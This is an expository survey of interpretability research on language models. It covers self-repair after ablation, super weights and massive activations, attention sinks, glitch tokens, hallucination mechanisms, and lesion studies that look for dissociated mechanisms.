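4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

score of a head = size of its effect without the main set − size of its effect with the main set present

The effect covers the model's whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes 283 runs per prompt, plus the intact run.

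The paper proves that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always do this job. Let q be 1 when the main set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the activity of a backup, normally 1. Suppose the model's support for the right answer is

support = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the second term is zero, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect, even though the backup is active. An irrelevant head with the same activity gives the same measurements. When q is 0, the support equals b, so removing the backup destroys the behaviour, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect. A score based only on each head's own activity and effect in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish the two heads.

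In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best of the four standard scores computed from the intact model did so 66.5% of the time.

The paper also tested whether any damage of this size would produce the same ranking. It searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, overall change in predictions and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the main set, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much harm their removal does.

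A further test checked whether the selected heads contribute to the repair. With the name movers removed, fixing the outputs of the top eight heads at their values from the intact network lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Fixing their outputs prevents the eight heads from responding to the damage, so some of the repair must depend on their response.

The headline score makes the method look more precise than it is, since only four of its top eight heads are among the eight known backups. A much simpler measurement, of how closely each head's activity in the intact model rises and falls with that of the name movers, scored 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, because the measurement compares heads with one another, but it means real backups leave traces that the perfectly hidden one in the proof does not. Removing the heads selected by this simpler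 measurement together with the name movers gave a result that resembled the removal of the known backups less closely.

The main test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is close to what the method does. The paper therefore also uses a second list of five backup heads, identified without removing the name movers, using only what heads attend to and write in the intact model. On that list, the method scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

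The results beyond this circuit are weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads. In three of the eight, however, removing heads selected by single ablation in the intact model did even more damage. The method is good at recovering one well-known set of backups, but it isn't yet clear how much it adds elsewhere.

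### Opposition that was there before the damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that some components always oppose the main ones. Removing a main component weakens the signal these opposing components respond to, so their opposition shrinks. They argue that researchers mistake this change for compensation, and that removing a component does not recruit a reserve.

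Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, with one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, supplied more than half of the preference for the right answer.

Instead of deleting the core, they changed its signal gradually. If a neuron's activity is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

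activity = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

The number λ controls how much the intervention changes the neuron's activity. At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally, at λ = 0 it has the same activity for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activity it would normally have for the other statement in the pair.

An ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so that the activity is 4 + 2λ. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which more than reverses its signal. For the partner statement, the activity is 4 − 2λ, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal. The same ablation can therefore have opposite effects on two statements that differ by a few words.

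Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, E, at different doses. They found that it roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no information about which statement the model is reading. The slope γ measures how the component responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

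One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its own contribution is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73:

| Dose | Signal from the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Normal | −1.06 |
| λ = 0 | Removed | −0.33 |
| λ = −1 | Reversed | +0.40 |

Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution to the right answer by 0.73, but the contribution is still negative. A researcher who saw only the increase might wrongly conclude that the neuron had started to support the right answer.

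Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a component if its slope was reliably different from zero. This shows that the component responds to the core, but not that it responds in a straight line. They also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ in the rest of the network.

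The researchers fitted each line to the contributions at doses of λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on contributions measured at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements better, with about a sixth of the squared error. The straight line is therefore a useful approximation, but only over the normal range. Below λ = −1, the response levels off.

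The weights also contain some evidence of the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes to the residual stream with the directions each later component reads from it. Closer alignment went with steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but it did not predict the sign of the slope. This supports the claim that the connection exists before anyone damages the model.

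They repeated the experiment on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which suppresses predicted tokens, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The slopes of the five backups that followed the law added up to only −0.31. This suggests that much of what looks like backup activity comes from head 10.7, which nobody had classified as a backup.

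### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, the weights don't change after an ablation, so every component still computes the same function of its inputs. The accounts differ on whether the components that compensate for the loss were nearly idle beforehand or already active and counteracting the part that was removed.

A straight line with a negative slope can come from a backup that contributed nothing in the intact model or from a component that opposed the answer there. In the proof above, the backup contributes 1 − q when its activity is 1. If the signal q could take values between 0 and 1, this would be the dose law with own = 1 and γ = −1. The backup would contribute nothing in the intact model, and its contribution would grow steadily as the signal weakened. To show that a component opposed the answer beforehand, its contribution at λ = 1, which is own + γ, has to be negative.

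Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effects of individual heads with and without the name movers, and their figures suggest that both kinds exist. The last column gives the slopes Ahmad and colleagues found.

| Head | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.89 |
| 11.2, backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.13 |
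| 10.2, backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.08 |

When the name movers were removed, heads 10.7 and 11.2 switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it, as the dose account predicts. Head 10.2 went from nearly idle to useful, as a reserve should. Three other heads listed as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so the label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently.

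If a backup switches on only after a serious failure, the effect of removing it should stay flat at first and then rise as the damage increases. In an experiment reported in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, weakening the name movers in four equal steps raised the average effect of removing a backup from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and then 0.104. These increases are almost equal, which favours a steady response over a switch. But the figures are averages over eight heads, and eight switches with different thresholds could also produce a fairly straight line.

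The two papers give conflicting results for head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are missing. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. They left the third name mover in place, but it is also in layer 10, and heads in the same layer cannot affect one another's output.

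A more likely reason is that the experiments remove different things. The dose changes only the difference between a name mover's outputs on two versions of a sentence and keeps their average, so even at λ = 0 the name movers still write something to the residual stream. Zero ablation removes the average as well. If head 10.6 responds to the absence of any strong output from the name movers, it would react to zero ablation but hardly at all to the dose.

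An experiment could test this by reducing the average and the difference separately, in small steps, and recording each backup on its own. A head would be a true reserve if it is idle in the intact model, does not respond to small reductions and becomes active after larger ones. It would be a counterweight if it works against the answer from the start and does so less in proportion to the reduction. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be wrong in that setting if a component had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation.

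### The balance changes with model size

Neither account has to hold for every model. Gupta and colleagues studied the name task in six Pythia models, which share the same training data but range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed enough of the main heads to directly take away 0.5 of the margin. The smallest model recovered to slightly above its original margin. In the largest model, 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered.

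To see what the repair depended on, researchers removed about 0.8 of the margin and kept some of the heads from responding by fixing their outputs at their normal values. They did this first for the main backup heads, then for the two heads that suppress predicted tokens.

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost when all heads can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Margin lost with backups fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
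| Margin lost with backups and suppressing heads fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, holding the backup heads fixed added 0.15 to the loss, and also holding the suppressing heads fixed added another 0.65. In the largest model, the first step added 0.30 and the second added 0.14. Weaker suppression therefore accounted for most of the repair in the smallest model, while the backup heads accounted for more of it in the largest, although the balance did not shift steadily across the sizes in between. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because some of the heads counted as backups may also have been suppressing heads whose effect weakened.

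Gupta and colleagues propose that models contain such opposition because the suppressing heads correct an overshoot by earlier layers. If so, self-repair would be a side effect of ordinary processing, not a safeguard against damage. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name rose above its final level partway through the layers, and later layers brought it back down. In the two largest, it was highest at the end. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together, but the researchers did not intervene on either during training, so the link remains a hypothesis.

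## Why can a few weights or one odd input break a model?

Self-repair can make an important part of a model look unimportant, but changing a single number out of billions can leave a model unable to write a sentence. Engineers found several of these critical numbers while compressing models, and researchers later found some of the same ones while investigating strange outputs.

### What compression broke

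Developers make models smaller by rounding their numbers. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs, but 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. A simple method spaces those values evenly across the range of a group of numbers:

step = (largest − smallest) / 255

If every number lies between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 and rounding does little harm. Changing one of them to 60 increases the step to 0.24, so all the others are rounded to one of about nine values.

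In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding worked for small language models but badly damaged models with more than about 6 billion weights. They traced the damage to a few outlier features, which are dimensions of the residual stream with unusually large values at many positions in the text. When they kept those dimensions in 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8, the large models worked about as well as before.

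### One weight among billions

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single "super weight" in an early feed-forward layer of Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. It multiplies an unusually large input, producing an enormous number in one dimension of the residual stream. That number persists through the later layers, and removing the weight shrinks it by 75%.

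| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight, but with the enormous number restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

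Restoring the enormous number recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way. The 43% may be too high, because two of the seven scores behind the last row match the intact model's to two decimal places, possibly through a copying error. Without those two scores, the recovery is about 31%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. Removing one to six weights raised perplexity from about 13 or less to more than 3,500. In five other models, removing the two largest weights of the same type had no effect, so they concluded that not all models have super weights. But they chose those weights by size, which had already proved a poor guide in Llama-7B, so they may have missed super weights in those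 five models.

Without its super weight, Llama-7B assigns about twice as much probability to "the", five times as much to full stops and ten times as much to commas. The intact model continues "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such tokens. Gregory warned against a very similar inference with his radio example. A model that can no longer use the context will probably predict the most common tokens, whatever the missing weight did.

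### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the enormous numbers and named them massive activations. When Llama-2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in its residual stream at a middle layer are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary with the text. They differ from the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues found, which are large at many positions. Llama-2-7B has ten outlier features, in other dimensions.

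Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity too large to compute and cut its accuracy from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. When the massive activations were instead set to their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy fell by 0.01 points. The massive activations are therefore permissive, in Otchy and colleagues' terms, because the model depends on them but gets almost no information from them about the text it is reading.

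The constant matters because of how attention works. Each head divides its attention among the positions up to the current one, and the shares must add up to 1. Often nothing in the text is relevant to a head's job, and many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which adds only a small, nearly constant term to their output. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

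A massive activation makes the sink easy for attention heads to find. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the normalisation before each attention layer, which divides a token's values by their overall size. At the first token of Llama-2-7B, the massive activations make that size so large that a typical value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004, and almost nothing remains except the two massive dimensions. Every sink position then looks nearly the same, whatever word is there, and heads can learn to attend to that pattern. The timing fits this explanation, since massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama (*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, 2026).

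### Models that do without them

If massive activations serve to give attention heads a place to put unused attention, a model with another place for it shouldn't develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head could attend to an extra learned slot instead of the text. The model performed as well as a standard one and developed no massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested other designs by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch. The sink ratio in the table measures how often heads rely on a sink.

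| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current text | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head that ignores the text | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

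A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. If the factor depends on the text, the model can reduce a head's output when the head has nothing to add, so the head no longer needs a sink. The sinks remain when the factor does not depend on the text, because the model cannot make this adjustment. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found no attention sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as in these experiments.

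The second and last rows show that massive activations and sinks can each occur largely without the other. Extra normalisation removed most of the massive activation but left the sinks, while training without short contexts removed most of the sinks but left even larger activations. So massive activations are only one way for a model to make a sink.

Zeroing the massive activations in Llama-2 showed that the trained model depends on them. Models trained under other conditions predict text equally well with far smaller activations, so language models in general don't need massive ones. Leavitt and Morcos similarly objected that silencing selective units in a trained network doesn't show whether networks in general need them.

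### Critical neurons and total collapse

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that a model can't lose. They ranked the neurons of 21 models by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then silenced them from the top until each model collapsed. Silencing three neurons was enough to collapse a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% without the first neuron, 46% without the first two and 0.0005% without all three. These results suggest that the neurons were redundant, but don't rule out that losing the third alone would have been enough, because the researchers silenced the neurons in a fixed order.

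Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, selected neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. Silencing 90 of these, out of 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reduced the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming to zero. Silencing 90 random neurons changed each score by about two points or less. Fixing the critical neurons at their average activity didn't restore the scores, whereas fixing massive activations at their average does preserve performance. The critical neurons may carry information that changes from token to token, although freezing so many neurons at once could also put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

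A score of zero on all four tests reveals little about what the model has lost. The general-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores zero is probably not giving answers in a usable form, in which case the test can't measure what it still knows. Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, also fell to zero on all four tests, but it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while silencing random neurons instead raised it to 17.2.

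Someone who ran only the programming test might have reported finding 90 programming neurons. But losing an ability helps to locate it only if other abilities survive. None of the other tested abilities did, so the critical neurons are necessary for programming but not specific to it.

The number of critical neurons also varies widely between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text, collapses when five neurons are silenced, while InstructBLIP, a similar model, collapses only after losing at least 1,200. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that LLaDA-8B failed without one dominant channel, but that Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy without its largest one.

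Training only a model's critical parts is not always a good way to teach it something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of a small model on science questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64%, though they tried this only once. Ji and colleagues, however, selected whole neurons instead of individual weights, and found that updating only the critical ones improved mathematics at least as much as updating the entire model.

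### When a repeated word looks like the first word

When asked to repeat a word many times, some models do so for a while and then write unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to attention sinks.

To make the first token a sink, a model has to detect which token is first. Llama-2 does this indirectly, using heads in its first attention layer that mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. Each head outputs a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and its output isn't a mixture. A neuron in the next layer produces the massive activation when it receives an unmixed output.

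A long run of one word also produces an almost unmixed output. Suppose that *k* other tokens come before *n* copies of a word, and that a head attends equally to all of them:

output = (*k* × average of the other tokens + *n* × the word's own vector) / (*k* + *n*)

As *n* grows, the output approaches the word's own vector, the same output the word would produce as the first token. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this for transformers. The neuron then responds to each copy as it would to the first token, and later heads attend to the copies as sinks.

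In Llama-2-7B this is neuron 7890. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model is in the same layer and connects neuron 7890 to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. Studies of compression, strange internal values and a strange failure thus led to the same connection.

If the explanation is right, the neurons behind the failure should also create the sink in ordinary text. When Yona and colleagues silenced these neurons in Llama-1, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, the size of the residual stream fell at the first token as well as at the repeated ones. The text contained repetitions, but the first token cannot attend to later tokens, so the result there still counts as a test of normal behaviour.

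The explanation also predicts that any token will become a sink if it can attend only to itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested this in Llama-2-7B by stopping one token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones. It became a new sink. Exaggerating the difference between the token's attention output and the average output also made it a sink, but just making its output larger did not.

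Yona and colleagues then held the neuron at its usual low activity everywhere except at the first token. This stopped the failure in their examples, and across 15 comparisons on standard tests no score changed by more than 1.9 points. The explanation is still incomplete. Some words never trigger the failure in Llama-2, the other models detect the first token differently, and the mechanism doesn't explain which unrelated text the model writes next.

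### Glitch tokens

A few vocabulary entries don't become sinks even when they come first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every entry in the vocabularies of seven models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 entries produced massive activations in first position. Most exceptions across the models were rare characters. Their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them at the input, had barely changed from their starting values.

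The same lack of training explains glitch tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Developers choose a model's vocabulary with a separate program, often using less text than they train the model on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that some entries may therefore appear rarely or never during training. The model has little chance to learn a useful embedding for such an entry, and its later layers receive an input they never learned to handle. *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists typical signs of glitch tokens, including unusually small embeddings and abnormal activity inside the network.

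Under this explanation, a token behaves normally because the model has seen it often enough, regardless of what it spells. Signs of poor training should then reveal glitch tokens, and *Fishing for Magikarp* presents automatic methods that find them this way in a range of models. The experiment with whole vocabularies also supports the explanation, since nearly all entries behaved alike in first position and the exceptions were mostly poorly trained. Both results are correlations. A more direct test would be to keep an ordinary word in the vocabulary but remove it from the training text, then check whether it becomes a glitch token.

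### Invented facts about half-familiar names

Language models sometimes invent facts about people they seem to recognise. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how the features affected one another. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up.

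"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that the model it studied declines to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer are active for questions in general, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore invent a fact when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't know the answer. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

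This explanation implies that familiarity helps determine whether the model answers at all, separately from whether it can recall the fact. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with the question about Michael Batkin, which the model normally, and correctly, declines to answer. When they switched on the features for familiar names while the model processed the question, it answered that he plays chess.

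This is stronger evidence than a lesion alone would give, because supplying the signal was enough to produce the error in an otherwise normal run. But the experiment covers only one model and a few names. The researchers also traced the features in a simplified copy of the model, a method that they say gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that the misfire can make a model invent a fact, but not how many invented facts arise this way.

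## Have dissociations revealed separate mechanisms in language models?

When researchers silenced the most critical neurons in Llama-3.1, the model lost every ability they tested, so the damage could not show which parts serve which ability. Since 2025, researchers have looked for lesions that harm one ability and spare another. They can make both lesions needed for a double dissociation in the same model, choose how much to remove, and compare the result with removing random parts. One pair of lesions produces a clear double dissociation in two Llama models. Most of the other results show a dissociation in only one direction or depend on how the researchers measured the damage.

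### Copying tokens and copying words

The clearest case comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that language models have two ways to copy text. The idea borrows from the dual-route model in reading research, in which skilled readers have two ways to get from print to speech. Token-copying heads, the familiar induction heads, find the next token and repeat it. Concept-copying heads pass on the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens.

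They found the heads by activation patching:

1. They wrote a prompt in which random tokens come before a name such as "waxwing", and then repeated the random tokens, so that the model should go on to repeat the name.
2. They replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy.
3. They inserted one head's output from the original prompt into the altered one and recorded how much more likely the right continuation became.

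The concept score measures the effect on the second token of the name ("ax" in "w-ax-wing"), which the model predicts one step after the position where the researchers inserted the head's output. A head that makes this token more likely is probably carrying information about the whole name. The token score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures the effect on the next token. Individual heads have small effects, and even the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points. In all four models tested, the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

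Feucht and colleagues then ranked the heads by each score and replaced the top heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. Each test prompt gave ten words and then began a second list, in which the model had to translate the words, give their synonyms or antonyms, capitalise them or repeat them. One version used meaningless strings of tokens instead of words.

| Task in Llama-2-7B | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
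|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

This is a strong crossover. When increasing numbers of concept heads were removed, the gap between performance on translation and on copying nonsense was widest at about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads.

Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads for their ability to copy random tokens, so it is unsurprising that removing them harmed nonsense copying. The concept heads are a better test. The researchers chose them because they helped to copy names exactly, yet removing them harmed translation and left exact copying of English words intact. A theory that these heads carry meaning predicts this result, unlike a theory that they merely copy longer strings.

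The errors also fit the theory. Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one. Feucht and colleagues compare these errors to those of a patient with deep dyslexia who read "canary" as "parrot". The comparison covers only semantic errors, but nearly all such patients also make visual ones.

### Where the two routes overlap

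The separation is less clean in the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept heads also harmed nonsense copying, and the two sets of heads overlapped more than in the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, so half of the double dissociation disappeared. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. Repeating the lesions on successive checkpoints of one model would show whether the two kinds of copying separate with training.

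In all four models, removing the concept heads harmed tasks that depend on meaning much more than tasks that depend on form, so this half of the result is more general than the full double dissociation. The effect is weaker for single-token words, probably because a head that copies the token also copies the whole word.

The concept lesion may also remove information about the task. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score is also the leading function-vector head. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as "translate into English". A model without this information will fail at translation even if it still represents the word's meaning.

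Feucht and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by patching. They took the outputs of the concept heads from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The patch had changed the meaning but not the language, which is good evidence that the concept heads carry word meanings. When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the meaning of the original word but switched to English, though this did not happen for every pair of languages.

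English copying survived each lesion on its own, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to the model using whichever route is left. If they are right that either route is enough, removing both sets of heads together should damage English copying far more than one would expect from the two separate lesions.

### Learning a task from examples

Function-vector heads are also part of a dispute about how models learn from a prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model usually answers "short" without being told to give antonyms. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that this kind of ability comes mainly from induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

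They identified induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from unshuffled prompts, and measured how far the model recovered. They used 26 tasks to choose the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the lesions. Each lesion replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages, and a control lesion did the same to randomly chosen heads.

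Removing function-vector heads harmed accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also harmed it more than removing random heads. In most models, however, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many heads of one kind also removes some of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, each time sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now harmed accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it badly. In the smallest model, removing the two kinds had similar effects.

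The 2022 paper had used a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Because each type of head mattered more on one of the two measures, the results show a double dissociation.

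The second measure suits this purpose poorly because damage can raise it. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a gain of 0.5. A lesion that raises the losses to 3.6 and 2.9 worsens both predictions but increases the gain to 0.7. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported earlier that removing most other heads seemed to improve this score, and gave the same explanation.

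A crossover rules out a single shared resource only if more of the resource never lowers a score, but the gain can fall when more of the resource is available. A severe lesion that raised early and late losses equally would leave the gain unchanged, while a mild lesion that raised only the late loss would reduce it. The severe lesion could still do more harm to learning from examples. Reporting the two losses separately would show whether this happened. The finding that function-vector heads matter more for learning from examples does not depend on the gain.

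### Grammars that no human language uses

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for a double dissociation between two kinds of grammatical rule. Human languages have hierarchical rules, which depend on how words group into phrases. The researchers invented linear rules, which depend only on word position. One makes "doesn't" the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". They gave six models ten labelled examples of a rule in English, Italian or Japanese and asked whether a new sentence followed it.

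For each rule, the researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". The sets for different hierarchical rules overlapped heavily, unlike those for linear rules, so the combined linear set was about twice as large. The researchers trimmed it to the same number of neurons in each layer as the hierarchical set. For a control lesion, they removed the same number of random neurons from each layer.

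Removing the hierarchical neurons harmed judgements about hierarchical rules more than either of the other lesions did. Removing the linear neurons did not have the corresponding effect on judgements about linear rules. The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the hierarchical and linear lesions had equal effects.

| Judgements tested | English | Italian | Japanese |
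|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rules | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Linear rules | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The bottom row doesn't rule out a special role for the linear neurons. Random guessing scores 50%, and the models were often close to that on linear rules before any damage, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama-3.1-70B judged 96% of simple English sentences correctly but only 61% of the same sentences in reverse order. On one of the Italian rules, no model scored above 51%. Matching the lesions in size also left about half of the linear neurons intact, and some linear rules may have needed some of those neurons.

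The hierarchical half of the result is stronger, but it varies between models. It was clearest in the two Llama-3.1 models, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen models. In Llama-2 and the smaller Qwen, neither lesion was selective. The researchers also used sentences of made-up words, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle", to test whether the hierarchical neurons simply respond to familiar text. The hierarchical neurons they had selected with real English still mattered more than the linear ones for judging hierarchical rules, so familiar vocabulary doesn't explain the effect.

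### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) chose which units to remove much as neuroscientists locate language areas in a brain scanner. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the units that most consistently responded more strongly to the sentences. In ten models, they removed between 0.125% and 1% of all units and tested grammar and general language understanding. For comparison, they also removed three random sets of the same size.

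Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations when the units were language-selective and by 0.1 when they were chosen at random. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool"s after losing 1% of the language-selective units, but completed the sentence normally after losing 1% of random units. The effect appeared in all ten models.

These results show that the units are necessary for language, but they are not a dissociation, because they don't show that any other ability survived. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept this, and point out that a model without its language units can't understand a question on any subject, so it fails every task given in words.

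The random lesions matched the others in size but not in severity. The researchers defined units as entries in the output of a whole layer, which is the residual stream. Silencing an entry therefore also discards whatever earlier layers had added to it. Some entries may also matter much more than others for reasons unrelated to language. A better control would silence random units from the same layers with similar typical activity.

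The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy behaved like a specialised reasoning system in three of ten models. Units that responded to stories about false beliefs behaved like a specialised system for social reasoning in four of ten.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that lesioning neurons selected for their contribution to language tasks largely spared other tasks. Language and other abilities may therefore be easier to separate by what neurons contribute than by how they respond.

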